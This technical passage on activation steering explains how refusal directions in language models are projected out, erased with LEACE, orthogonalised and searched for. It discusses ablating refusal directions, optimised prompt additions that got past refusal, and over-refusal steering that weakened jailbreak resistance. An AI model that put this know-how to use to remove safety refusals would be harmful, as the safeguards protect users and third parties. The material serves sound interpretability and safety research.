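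If v has length one and a cosine of c with the reference, the residual has length √(1 − c²). In Son and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model, the ignorance and safety directions had a cosine of 0.745, so projecting one out of the other would leave a residual of length 0.67.

The researcher can use the residual v⊥ at its original length of 0.67 or rescale it to length one, which multiplies the dose by about 1.5. Since v = c r̂ + v⊥, the effect of v is, to first order, the effect of c r̂ plus the effect of v⊥, so the original length is right for measuring how much of v's effect comes from outside the reference direction. Rescaling shows the residual's effect at the same strength as v, which may make a weak component look important.

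Ablation always needs a vector of length one. The unscaled residual has length 0.67, so using it in the ablation formula would remove only 0.67², or about 44%, of the activation's component along that direction.

### Several references

To remove several references, the researcher must first orthonormalise them, which means replacing them with perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same space. For two references,

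q₁ = r̂₁

q₂ = r₂ − (r₂·q₁)q₁, scaled to length one

v⊥ = v − (v·q₁)q₁ − (v·q₂)q₂

Without this step, subtracting each reference's projection removes the part they share twice. For example, if r̂₁ and r̂₂ have a cosine of 0.6 and v = r̂₁, nothing should remain, but subtracting the two separate projections gives r̂₁ − r̂₁ − 0.6r̂₂ = −0.6r̂₂. Projecting out r̂₁ and then r̂₂ also fails in general, because the second subtraction puts some of r̂₁ back.

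If two references nearly coincide, q₂ may consist mostly of sampling noise. At a cosine of 0.96, the remainder used to compute q₂ is only 0.28 times as long as r₂. A singular value decomposition of the references shows which axes have small singular values, so the researcher can drop them.

Projecting out each additional axis also removes part of v by chance. If fitted directions vary along effectively 40 axes, projecting out 11 unrelated references removes about 11/40 of the squared length of v. A suitable control is to project out the same number of directions for unrelated behaviours.

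### Splitting two directions around their bisector

Son and colleagues split their directions differently. They scaled both to length one, took the unit vector halfway between them as the common direction, and divided each original direction into a common part along this vector and a specific remainder. For two directions with a cosine of c, the lengths of the parts are

common = √((1 + c)/2)

specific = √((1 − c)/2)

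They report common parts of 0.92 to 0.95 and specific parts of 0.32 to 0.39, and conclude that the shared component dominates. But these values follow entirely from the cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, so they add no evidence. Two unrelated directions with a cosine of 0 would still have a common part of 0.71. The ignorance and safety directions of Itai and colleagues, which have a cosine of only 0.19, would have a common part of 0.77.

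The two specific remainders are also opposites. If k̂ and ŝ are the ignorance and safety directions scaled to length one, the remainders are (k̂ − ŝ)/2 and (ŝ − k̂)/2, so adding the ignorance remainder is the same as subtracting the safety remainder. Son and colleagues also projected both directions onto the ignorance remainder from the final layer and found that the projections had opposite signs, which the definition guarantees at that layer.

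Neither remainder is perpendicular to the other behaviour's direction. At c = 0.745, the ignorance remainder has a cosine of −0.36 with the safety direction, so adding it also pushes activations away from safety refusal. The bisector split is useful for studying what distinguishes two behaviours, but plain projection is better for testing whether one direction has an effect of its own, because it leaves a residual with no component along the reference.

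The result of plain projection depends on which direction is the reference. Removing ŝ from k̂ and removing k̂ from ŝ give two residuals with a cosine of −c. At c = 0.745, the residuals point in largely opposite directions, so steering with them may well have opposite effects.

### Errors in the reference

A fitted reference is an estimate, so projecting it out leaves some of the true reference behind. Suppose v equals the true reference t, and the fitted r̂ has a cosine of 0.9 with it. The residual is t − 0.9r̂, which has length 0.44 instead of zero. Its dot product with t is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so its cosine with the true reference is 0.19/0.44, or about 0.44. A researcher who steered with this residual might wrongly conclude that v has an effect separate from the reference's.

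More generally, let a be the cosine between the fitted and true references. If the error in r̂ is perpendicular to v, the projection leaves a fraction 1 − a² of v's component along the true reference. The cosine between two independent fits of the reference is a², by the formula for the noise ceiling. A cosine of 0.97 between fits therefore means that 3% of the component remains, and a cosine of 0.75 means that 25% remains. The remaining fraction should be small for the category directions of Joad and colleagues in Gemma, where refits had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. It would be at least a fifth in the layers of the trained Qwen models where Nguyen and colleagues found cosines of 0.7 to 0.8.

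Researchers can detect this problem with a held-out reference. They fit the reference on half of its prompts, project it out of the direction, and compare the residual with a reference fitted on the other half. If both fits in the extreme example have a cosine of 0.9 with the true reference, the residual has a cosine of 0.39 with the held-out one. The residual's cosine with the reference used in the projection is zero by construction, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

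Using more prompts for the reference reduces the leakage. Multiplying the subtracted amount by 1/a² would cancel the leakage on average but also add more of the reference's sampling error to the residual. Neither method helps if the reference prompts cover only some kinds of refusal. In that case, it is safer to fit references on several datasets and remove the whole space they span.

### Perpendicular directions with correlated readouts

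Even if v and r are perpendicular, the readouts h·v and h·r can be correlated over a set of prompts. Their covariance is vᵀΣr, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1. The vectors v = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their readouts have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and a variance of 10 each, so their correlation is 0.8.

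The covariance version of the projection removes this correlation:

v_Σ = v − (vᵀΣr / rᵀΣr) r

This is equivalent to regressing one readout on the other and keeping the residual. In the example, v_Σ = (1, 1) − 0.8(1, −1) = (0.2, 1.8). Its readout is uncorrelated with that of r, but the vector has a cosine of −0.62 with r, so adding it to the activations would reduce their component along r.

The covariance version is the right choice for a detector, such as a caution score that should not just track the refusal score. It is reliable only on prompts like those used to estimate Σ, because the correlation can differ in other data. For steering, the plain projection is usually better because adding the resulting direction doesn't change the activation's component along the reference.

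Later layers can still mix two orthogonal directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two orthogonal refusal directions changed how strongly the activations represented the other. Independent concepts also do not have to be orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts cannot all be orthogonal to each other in a two-dimensional space. Some of the overlap that a projection removes may therefore come from having too few dimensions rather than from a shared mechanism.

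### Erasing the reference from the activations

Concept erasure edits activations so that a linear model can no longer predict a label from them. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. No linear predictor then has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.

With two classes, such as harmful and harmless prompts, the edit must cancel the difference in means, δ. Directional ablation along δ already does this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. If Σ is invertible and μ is the overall mean activation, the formula for two classes reduces to

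h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

If the coordinates again have variances of 9 and 1, with δ = (1, 1) and μ = 0, ablation subtracts 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ from each coordinate. LEACE subtracts 0.1h₁ + 0.9h₂, giving more weight to h₂ because it has less unrelated variation. The average squared change is 5 with ablation and 1.8 with LEACE.

If r = Σ⁻¹δ, the weight vector of a standard linear classifier, then applying v_Σ, the detector from the covariance version of the projection, to the original activations gives the same scores, up to a constant, as applying v after LEACE. If r is instead the difference in means, the plain projection makes the class means of the readout equal, but the covariance version generally does not.

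The choice of erasure method can change an experiment's conclusion. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of LLaMA 7B. Prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an earlier method that ignores correlations between features. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect. They conclude that using only the earlier method would have led them to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech. They also fitted each layer's eraser after applying the edits to all earlier layers, because each edit changes the activations that follow. The same precaution makes sense when projecting out a reference direction at several layers.

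*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still have a high AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0, while harmful prompts score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a random harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes an eraser that also keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, which is useful when another behaviour must survive the erasure. This eraser would be a poor way to test whether a behaviour depends on the reference, because it preserves the behaviour's whole difference in means, including the part that overlaps with the reference.

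### Partial orthogonalisation

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, wanted to reduce refusals of harmless requests with alarming wording without affecting refusals of harmful ones. They fitted a false-refusal direction w by contrasting alarming-looking requests with ordinary harmless ones. Their reference r contrasted harmful requests with the same harmless ones. They then subtracted an adjustable share of the overlap:

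w′ = w − λ(w·r̂)r̂

With λ = 1 this is the full projection, and with λ = 0 it leaves w unchanged. The paper prints the formula without scaling the reference to length one, and so does *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), which uses the method as a baseline. Applied as printed, the formula would subtract 16 times too much for a reference of length 4.

The table shows how λ changes a unit direction whose cosine with r̂ starts at 0.745. The last column is the squared cosine. If an activation lies entirely along r̂, this is the share of its component along r̂ that ablating w′ removes.

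| λ | Component along r̂ | Length of w′ | Cosine with r̂ | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Setting λ to 0.5 halves the component along the reference but lowers the cosine only from 0.75 to 0.49, because the vector also becomes shorter.

A researcher testing what a residual direction does on its own needs to remove the full projection, since any remaining component along the reference could explain the result. Partial removal is useful for adjusting a model's behaviour when some effect on the reference behaviour is acceptable. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that lowering λ made models comply with more of the alarming-looking requests, but also with more harmful ones.

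Because w and r share a control set, the full projection has a simple geometric meaning. Let p, q and b be the mean activations on alarming-looking, harmful and ordinary harmless requests. Then w = p − b, r = q − b, and

w′ = p − [(1 − β)b + βq], with β = (w·r)/‖r‖²

The expression in square brackets is the point closest to p on the line through the harmless and harmful means. If the three means form an equilateral triangle, this point is halfway between b and q. The residual therefore contrasts alarming-looking requests with a mixture of the other two kinds. It also keeps anything peculiar to the alarming-looking dataset, such as its style, unless the reference contains it. The three sets came from different collections, so such differences are likely.

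Wang, Hu and colleagues applied the projection to candidate directions from many layers and token positions, then selected the most effective result. In Llama-3-8B, the best candidates for the reference direction were concentrated at layer 13, while the best false-refusal candidates were mostly at layer 24 as λ increased to 0.6. Selecting again after the projection can produce a better intervention, but comparing w with w′ then also means comparing two layers. A test of the projection alone should therefore keep the layer and position fixed.

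They also ablated the selected direction at every layer, although the projection makes it perpendicular to the reference only at the layer where they fitted it. At other layers, the reference may point in a different direction and overlap with w′. The cosine between w′ and the reference at each layer would measure this overlap.

### Removing a nuisance subspace before fitting

Unwanted variation, such as differences in topic, may also spread over many directions. When Zhuang and colleagues built their vector for rechecking in mathematical reasoning, they removed a small subspace linked to the content of the questions. They ran the model on the text of 100 questions without solutions, averaged each question's activations over its tokens, and subtracted the mean over all questions. A singular value decomposition then gave the axes along which the questions differed most. With the top four as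 the columns of a matrix V, they replaced each example's difference vector d with

d⊥ = d − V(Vᵀd)

Projecting the activations and then taking the difference in means gives the same vector as taking the difference first and then projecting it, because both operations are linear. The order matters for a trained classifier, because if the projection comes first, training can adjust the classifier's other weights to make up for the missing axes.

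To choose how many axes to remove, Zhuang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify a question's mathematical subject from what remained of the activations. Accuracy was 65% with nothing removed, 60% after removing two axes and 25% after removing four. It fell to 5% after removing 16, well below the 14% expected from guessing among seven subjects. This suggests that the test was biased, perhaps because they fitted the axes on the same 100 questions. The test also measures the content of the questions, and does not show how much of that content was in the steering vector.

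The projection made little difference to steering. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, it raised accuracy from 42.6% to 44.2% on its own, and from 49.6% to 50.4% when combined with keeping only the stable control points. These gains are eight and four questions out of 500, and both are smaller than the 2.3-point standard deviation across vectors built from random samples of control points. At two lower steering strengths, the projected vector did slightly worse than the original.

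Removing a nuisance subspace makes most sense when the researcher can estimate it from data in which the behaviour does not vary. For refusal, this data could be harmless requests on many topics. If harmful and harmless requests are decomposed together, the refusal direction might be among the top axes, and projecting out those axes would remove the behaviour along with the nuisance. Closely matched prompts are preferable where available, because they cancel differences in topic without removing any axis from the activations.

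## Testing whether the residual direction still carries the behaviour

Suppose a caution direction v has a cosine of 0.6 with a refusal direction r̂, and adding v makes a model hedge more. Projection splits v into a part along r̂ and a residual, but we have to intervene on the model to find out what each part does. The test below combines standard controls with ordinary algebra. Several published experiments cover parts of it, but the full protocol has not been published.

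### The vectors to compare

If v has length one, its component along the reference has length 0.6 and the residual v⊥ has length 0.8. The researcher adds each vector in the table at the same layer and token positions.

| Vector added | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction v | 1 | The whole effect |
| Part along the reference, 0.6r̂ | 0.6 | The contribution of the overlap |
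| Residual v⊥ | 0.8 | The contribution of the rest of v |
| Residual rescaled to length one | 1 | How well the residual steers at v's strength |
| Random directions perpendicular to r̂ and v | 0.8 and 1 | The effect of any push of that size |

A single random direction is too weak a control, because some random directions also change behaviour. If the researcher draws 20 with the same covariance as the activations, a residual with no special effect would still change the behaviour more than all 20 in about one of every 21 tests. A stricter control is a direction for an unrelated behaviour, such as writing poetry, with the reference direction projected out in the same way.

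The effects of the two parts may not add up to the effect of v. Suppose a model hedges when some internal score exceeds 2, and 0.6r̂ and v⊥ each raise the score from 0 to 1.2. Adding both parts makes the model hedge, but adding either one alone does not. Counting hedged answers when each part is tested separately would therefore miss both contributions. A graded outcome, such as the log-probability of a hedged opening minus that of a plain one, would show them.

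For ablation, the researcher removes v, r̂ and v⊥ in separate runs, then removes the plane spanned by v and r̂. If removing r̂ alone has the same effect as removing the plane, the behaviour does not depend on the residual. A vector's length does not affect its ablation, so each ablation needs only one version. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions.

This experiment requires three sets of prompts: one for fitting the directions, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test, preferably from a different collection. A reference direction fitted on held-out prompts shows how much of the true reference direction remains in the residual because the original fit was noisy. The final test should include prompts that call for the behaviour, ordinary prompts, and harmless prompts with alarming wording to measure over-refusal. It also needs a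 capability benchmark and a check that answers are coherent. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count an answer as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended behaviour, so a vector cannot score well just by making the output incoherent.

A small test set cannot show that a residual direction has no effect. If the model hedges on none of 100 prompts, the true hedging rate could still be about 3%.

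### Holding the reference component fixed in later layers

A residual direction can be exactly perpendicular to the reference direction and still affect the model's behaviour through it. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the reference direction points along the first, and the model refuses if that entry exceeds 2 near the end of the network. If the next layer adds half of the second entry to the first, then adding the residual (0, 6) to a harmless prompt's activation of (0, 0) gives (3, 6) one layer later, and the model refuses.

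To block this route, the researcher adds the residual and resets the reference component in every later layer to its value in an unsteered run. If h₀ is the unsteered activation at a later layer, h the steered one and r̂ the reference fitted at that layer, then

h′ = h + [(h₀ − h)·r̂] r̂

In the example, this changes (3, 6) back to (0, 6), and the model no longer refuses, so the residual's whole effect went through the reference. If the model also refused whenever the second entry exceeded 5, it would still refuse after this change, and the residual would also affect the behaviour without going through the reference.

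Real models change steering vectors a great deal between layers. Sinii and colleagues trained one reasoning vector at a time at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed the shift each one caused. The shift from the vector at layer 14 had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, and only 0.18 with the one trained at layer 18. Yet by the end of the network, the average shifts from all the vectors except the last layer's had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another. Vectors that have low cosines with one another in the middle of a model can therefore have similar effects by the end, which a cosine at the steered layer would not reveal.

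The researcher has to apply the corrections layer by layer, because each one changes the input to the following layers. The steered and unsteered runs must also process the same text. They do at the end of the prompt, so the simplest and cleanest outcome to measure is the model's score for the first word of its answer. For longer answers, the researcher can run the unsteered model on the text that the steered model has written so far. But once that text contains an apology, the unsteered model will probably continue the refusal too, and its reference component will rise.

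Three checks show whether the correction works as intended. It should change nothing when no vector is added. When the researcher adds the reference and holds its component fixed, most of the reference's effect should disappear. If it does not, the fitted references miss part of the route by which the reference affects behaviour, and a surviving residual effect would be weak evidence of a separate route. Holding the component along a random direction fixed should leave the residual's effect mostly intact. If it does not, the correction itself may be disrupting the model.

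| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The residual does no more than random directions, and 0.6r̂ reproduces most of v's effect | v worked mainly through its overlap with the reference |
| Neither part works alone, but v does | The two parts combine, probably to cross a threshold |
| The residual works only after rescaling | It can steer the behaviour but contributes little to v's effect |
| The residual works, but not with the reference component held fixed | It acts through the reference in later layers |
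| The residual works even with the reference component held fixed | The behaviour has a route outside the fitted references |
| Adding the residual works, but ablating it changes nothing | The residual can cause the behaviour, but the model does not need it |
| The residual works, but coherence or benchmark scores fall sharply | The push may be disrupting the model in general |

Even the fifth result does not show what the other route is. If the reference prompts covered only some kinds of refusal, the residual direction may represent another kind.

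### A search for perpendicular refusal directions

One can also search for a new direction that is perpendicular to the reference and controls the same behaviour, instead of subtracting the reference from an existing direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* does this for refusal by training a vector with gradient descent on three goals. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

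Vectors trained without any constraint worked about as well as differences in means. The paper compares the two at the same layer in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A classifier scored the answers to harmful requests, giving more harmful answers higher scores. Average scores after ablating either kind of direction ranged from 53% to 80%, and the two kinds never differed by more than 2.3 points in the same model. Ablating the trained vectors affected TruthfulQA accuracy less. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 52.8% when the difference in means was ablated and to 56.7% when the trained vector was ablated.

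The trained vector was next required to be perpendicular to the difference in means, and the search still found directions that control refusal. A perpendicular direction can have a first-order effect on refusal unless the difference in means points exactly along the gradient of the refusal score. For example, if the difference in means has a cosine of 0.8 with the gradient, a perpendicular vector can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with the gradient, and so up to three quarters of the first-order effect of the difference in means.

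Such a search also doesn't replace the residual test, because it shows only that some perpendicular direction affects refusal. The residual of a particular caution direction might be a different vector that has no effect on refusal.

The training targets further limit what the result shows. The researchers took these targets from the model's answers while steering it with the difference-in-means vector, so they trained each new vector to reproduce that vector's effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have made separate mechanisms harder to find.

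The same method can look for several perpendicular vectors at once whose combinations with non-negative weights all control refusal too. These combinations form a cone. The paper reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, though larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones. The paper concludes that a single linear direction does not govern refusal.

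But a cone could also surround one gradient. If five perpendicular unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.45 with the gradient, all their non-negative combinations raise the score to first order, and their sum points along the gradient. The ablation results are harder to explain this way, because ablating one of the five vectors would remove only 20% of an activation's component along the gradient. That might be enough to stop the model refusing requests it barely refuses, but probably not most harmful ones.

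### Representational independence

To test whether perpendicular directions interfere with each other, the researchers ablated one direction and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer, using 128 harmful prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the trained vector made the activations in later layers less aligned with the difference in means, and ablating the difference in means made them less aligned with the trained vector. Other models showed similar effects.

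The cause is probably the same as in the two-entry example. If a block uses the trained vector's component when it writes along the difference in means, ablating that component makes it write less. The fall in cosine probably reflects a smaller component along the difference in means rather than a change in activation length, because ablation shortens the activation, which on its own would raise the cosine.

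*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* therefore proposes a stricter requirement, called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

Here x is the activation in an ordinary run. The ablated activation comes from a run with the other direction removed at every layer, so the definition includes indirect effects from earlier layers. To find such directions, the researchers added the average squared difference between the two sides to the training loss. They left out the last tenth of the layers, where the requirement would have restricted the model's output too much.

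The search produced several directions that were independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each affected refusal much more than random vectors did, but directions found later worked less well. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the one that did best on a validation set. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and ablating four had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Ablating differences in means from several layers brought no such improvement.

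A single mechanism could also produce the gains from combining directions, which the paper takes as evidence that refusal depends on several separate mechanisms. Suppose later layers read refusal from a single vector w, and four perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with it. Ablating one removes 25% of an activation's component along w, and ablating all four removes the whole component, so the effect grows with each added direction. Differences in means from neighbouring layers are often similar, so ablating several of them would remove little more than ablating one.

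Two directions could also meet the definition of independence while sharing the last stage of the mechanism. If λ and μ both feed into a third direction that controls refusal, ablating one need not affect how strongly the other appears in the activations.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary text can suppress the component along such a direction. They optimised additions to harmful prompts to do this, and the component fell. The altered prompts got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so the 36% can't be attributed to this direction alone.

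Representational independence and the held-reference condition both address the problem that steering along a residual direction can disturb the reference. A search for independent directions selects vectors that don't disturb it. Holding the reference component fixed works for any residual, even one that would otherwise disturb the reference, and shows how much of the residual's effect remains.

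### How many dimensions refusal needs

Wang, Miehling and colleagues count dimensions differently. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the size of the smallest subspace that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Let S(k) be the success rate with a subspace of k dimensions. A behaviour has dimensionality t if, for both addition and ablation,

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

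Steering improves as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then levels off. The value of t can be one even if many perpendicular directions work, because t is the number of directions a researcher needs to use together. The dimension of a refusal cone is instead the number of perpendicular directions that each work alone.

They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For refusals that come from safety training, they took the difference in activation between the harmful and harmless prompts in each of 200 pairs. They extracted subspaces from these differences by clustering, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis. Clustering with a single cluster gives the ordinary difference in means.

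One dimension was enough for safety refusal in both Qwen and Llama, as Arditi and colleagues also found. All three methods produced a working direction in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed to produce one in Llama. Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that different directions can give similar control.

The Llama result is weak evidence that a different direction works, since the two successful methods may have found almost the same direction. If the 200 differences are mostly a common vector plus some variation, that vector dominates both the mean and the first singular vector. The cosine between the two directions would show how similar they are, but the paper does not report it. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean and then finds the axis along which the differences vary most, so its success in Qwen is better evidence.

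To study refusal in general contexts, they asked harmless questions and instructed the model to refuse everything. They contrasted refusals with helpful answers to the same question and read the activations at the end of the answer. Even five-dimensional subspaces did not control refusal reliably. In Llama, the clustering method's success at inducing refusal levelled off at about three dimensions, but ablation did not suppress refusal in any of four test settings, including plain harmful requests. In Qwen, ablation altered refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The subspaces from safety refusal also did little against refusals when the model was instructed to refuse every request.

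Wang, Miehling and colleagues infer that general refusal has a much richer geometry, but their failed attempts don't show that it needs more than five dimensions. The definition concerns the smallest subspace that works, and they tried only three ways of constructing one. A direction trained by gradient descent might still work.

The readout position could also explain the failure, since activations at the end of an answer may encode the presence of a refusal in the text rather than what made the model refuse. A model instructed to refuse everything may also be using a general ability to follow instructions. One could test this by instructing the model to answer in French and ablating a direction for French. If the model still answered in French, the failure would have little to do with refusal.

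The difference between the two kinds of refusal is another reason to project out references for both in the residual test. If the only reference is fitted on harmful requests, a caution direction could remain after projection and still make the model decline.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors or only a few

In 2024, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Turner reported more than 800 perpendicular steering vectors that make a model write code. Sinii and colleagues looked for the same pattern in mathematical reasoning and did not find it. They trained three mutually perpendicular vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the original single vectors had raised mean accuracy from 14.3% to 40.0% and 39.2%. Each additional perpendicular vector was less effective than the one before.

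The order of training is a more likely cause of the decline than a shortage of dimensions, which cannot explain it because two vectors take up only two of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. The first vector can use the direction that helps most across problems, but the second has to do without it, and the third has to do without the best two. The independent refusal directions also became less effective as the search went on, which the researchers suggest may be due to the growing number of constraints.

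The first-order account also limits how many perpendicular vectors can be strong. If v₁ to v_n are perpendicular unit vectors and g is the gradient of the behaviour score, then

(g·v₁)² + (g·v₂)² + … + (g·v_n)² ≤ ‖g‖²

Three equally effective orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of up to 0.58 with the gradient. For 800 such vectors, the limit is 0.035, about twice the typical value for a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional stream. To match the first-order effect of a vector with a cosine of 0.3, each would have to be at least eight times as long. If all 800 vectors reliably make the model write code, they must either be long or depend on effects that the gradient does not capture.

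Writing code may also be easier to cause than solving mathematics problems correctly. Once a model has written the first line of a program, that line makes it more likely to continue, so a vector may only need to change the opening. A correct solution to a mathematics problem requires a long series of good steps. Vectors of quite different strength can also all count as successful if the test is only whether the answer contains code, whereas accuracy falls whenever a vector helps with fewer problems.

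Two tests could help distinguish these explanations. Training perpendicular vectors for both behaviours in one model, with the same method and vector length, would show whether the behaviour matters. Measuring the probability of a code-like opening would show whether later code vectors are as strong as the first. The comparison should again include random vectors of the same length.

### Separating over-refusal from refusal

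Wang, Hu and colleagues used projection to reduce refusals of harmless but alarming-looking requests while keeping refusals of harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé tested this method and four others on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They distinguish three things that steering should preserve: general ability, refusal of plain harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests inside a jailbreak. To test the last of these, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. Each cell of the table gives the projection method's result before and after steering, calculated from the changes they report.

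| Model | Answers alarming-looking requests | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

The method from Wang, Hu and colleagues reduced over-refusal in every model, as intended, and also on a second benchmark not used in the fitting. Safety on plain harmful requests hardly changed, and scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed within four points of the originals. But every model became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost half of its resistance to them.

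A general drop in the model's tendency to refuse could explain the Llama-3.1-8B figures. The model already refused jailbreaks only about half the time, so a small shift would affect many of them but few plain harmful requests, which lay far from the refusal threshold. This doesn't explain the results for the other three models, which became slightly safer on plain harmful requests and less safe under jailbreaks. Steering must have affected the two kinds of prompt differently in those models.

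Goyal and Daumé offer a reason. When they plotted Qwen2.5-7B's activations along the two main axes of variation, harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests may therefore affect jailbroken requests too. Projection protects only the reference direction, which came from plain harmful requests. Adding jailbreaks to the reference data might help, but they caution that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

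They also compared unconstrained versions of the four other methods with constrained versions, which included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour. Including these refusals made little difference, and jailbreak resistance fell in both versions. Averaged over the four models, it fell by 19 points with the constrained difference in means and by 14 with the projection method. The difference in means reduced over-refusal by 17 points on the first benchmark and 25 on the second, while the projection method reduced it by 13 and 35.

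This comparison cannot isolate the benefit of projection, because the projection method ablates its vector while the others add theirs. The study does not test ablating the false-refusal direction without first projecting out the refusal direction. Running both versions at the same layer would show what projection contributes. Holding the refusal component at its unsteered value in later layers would then help to explain the remaining loss of jailbreak resistance. If resistance returned, the projected vector must have been weakening refusal through the refusal direction. Otherwise, jailbreak resistance must depend partly on something outside that direction.
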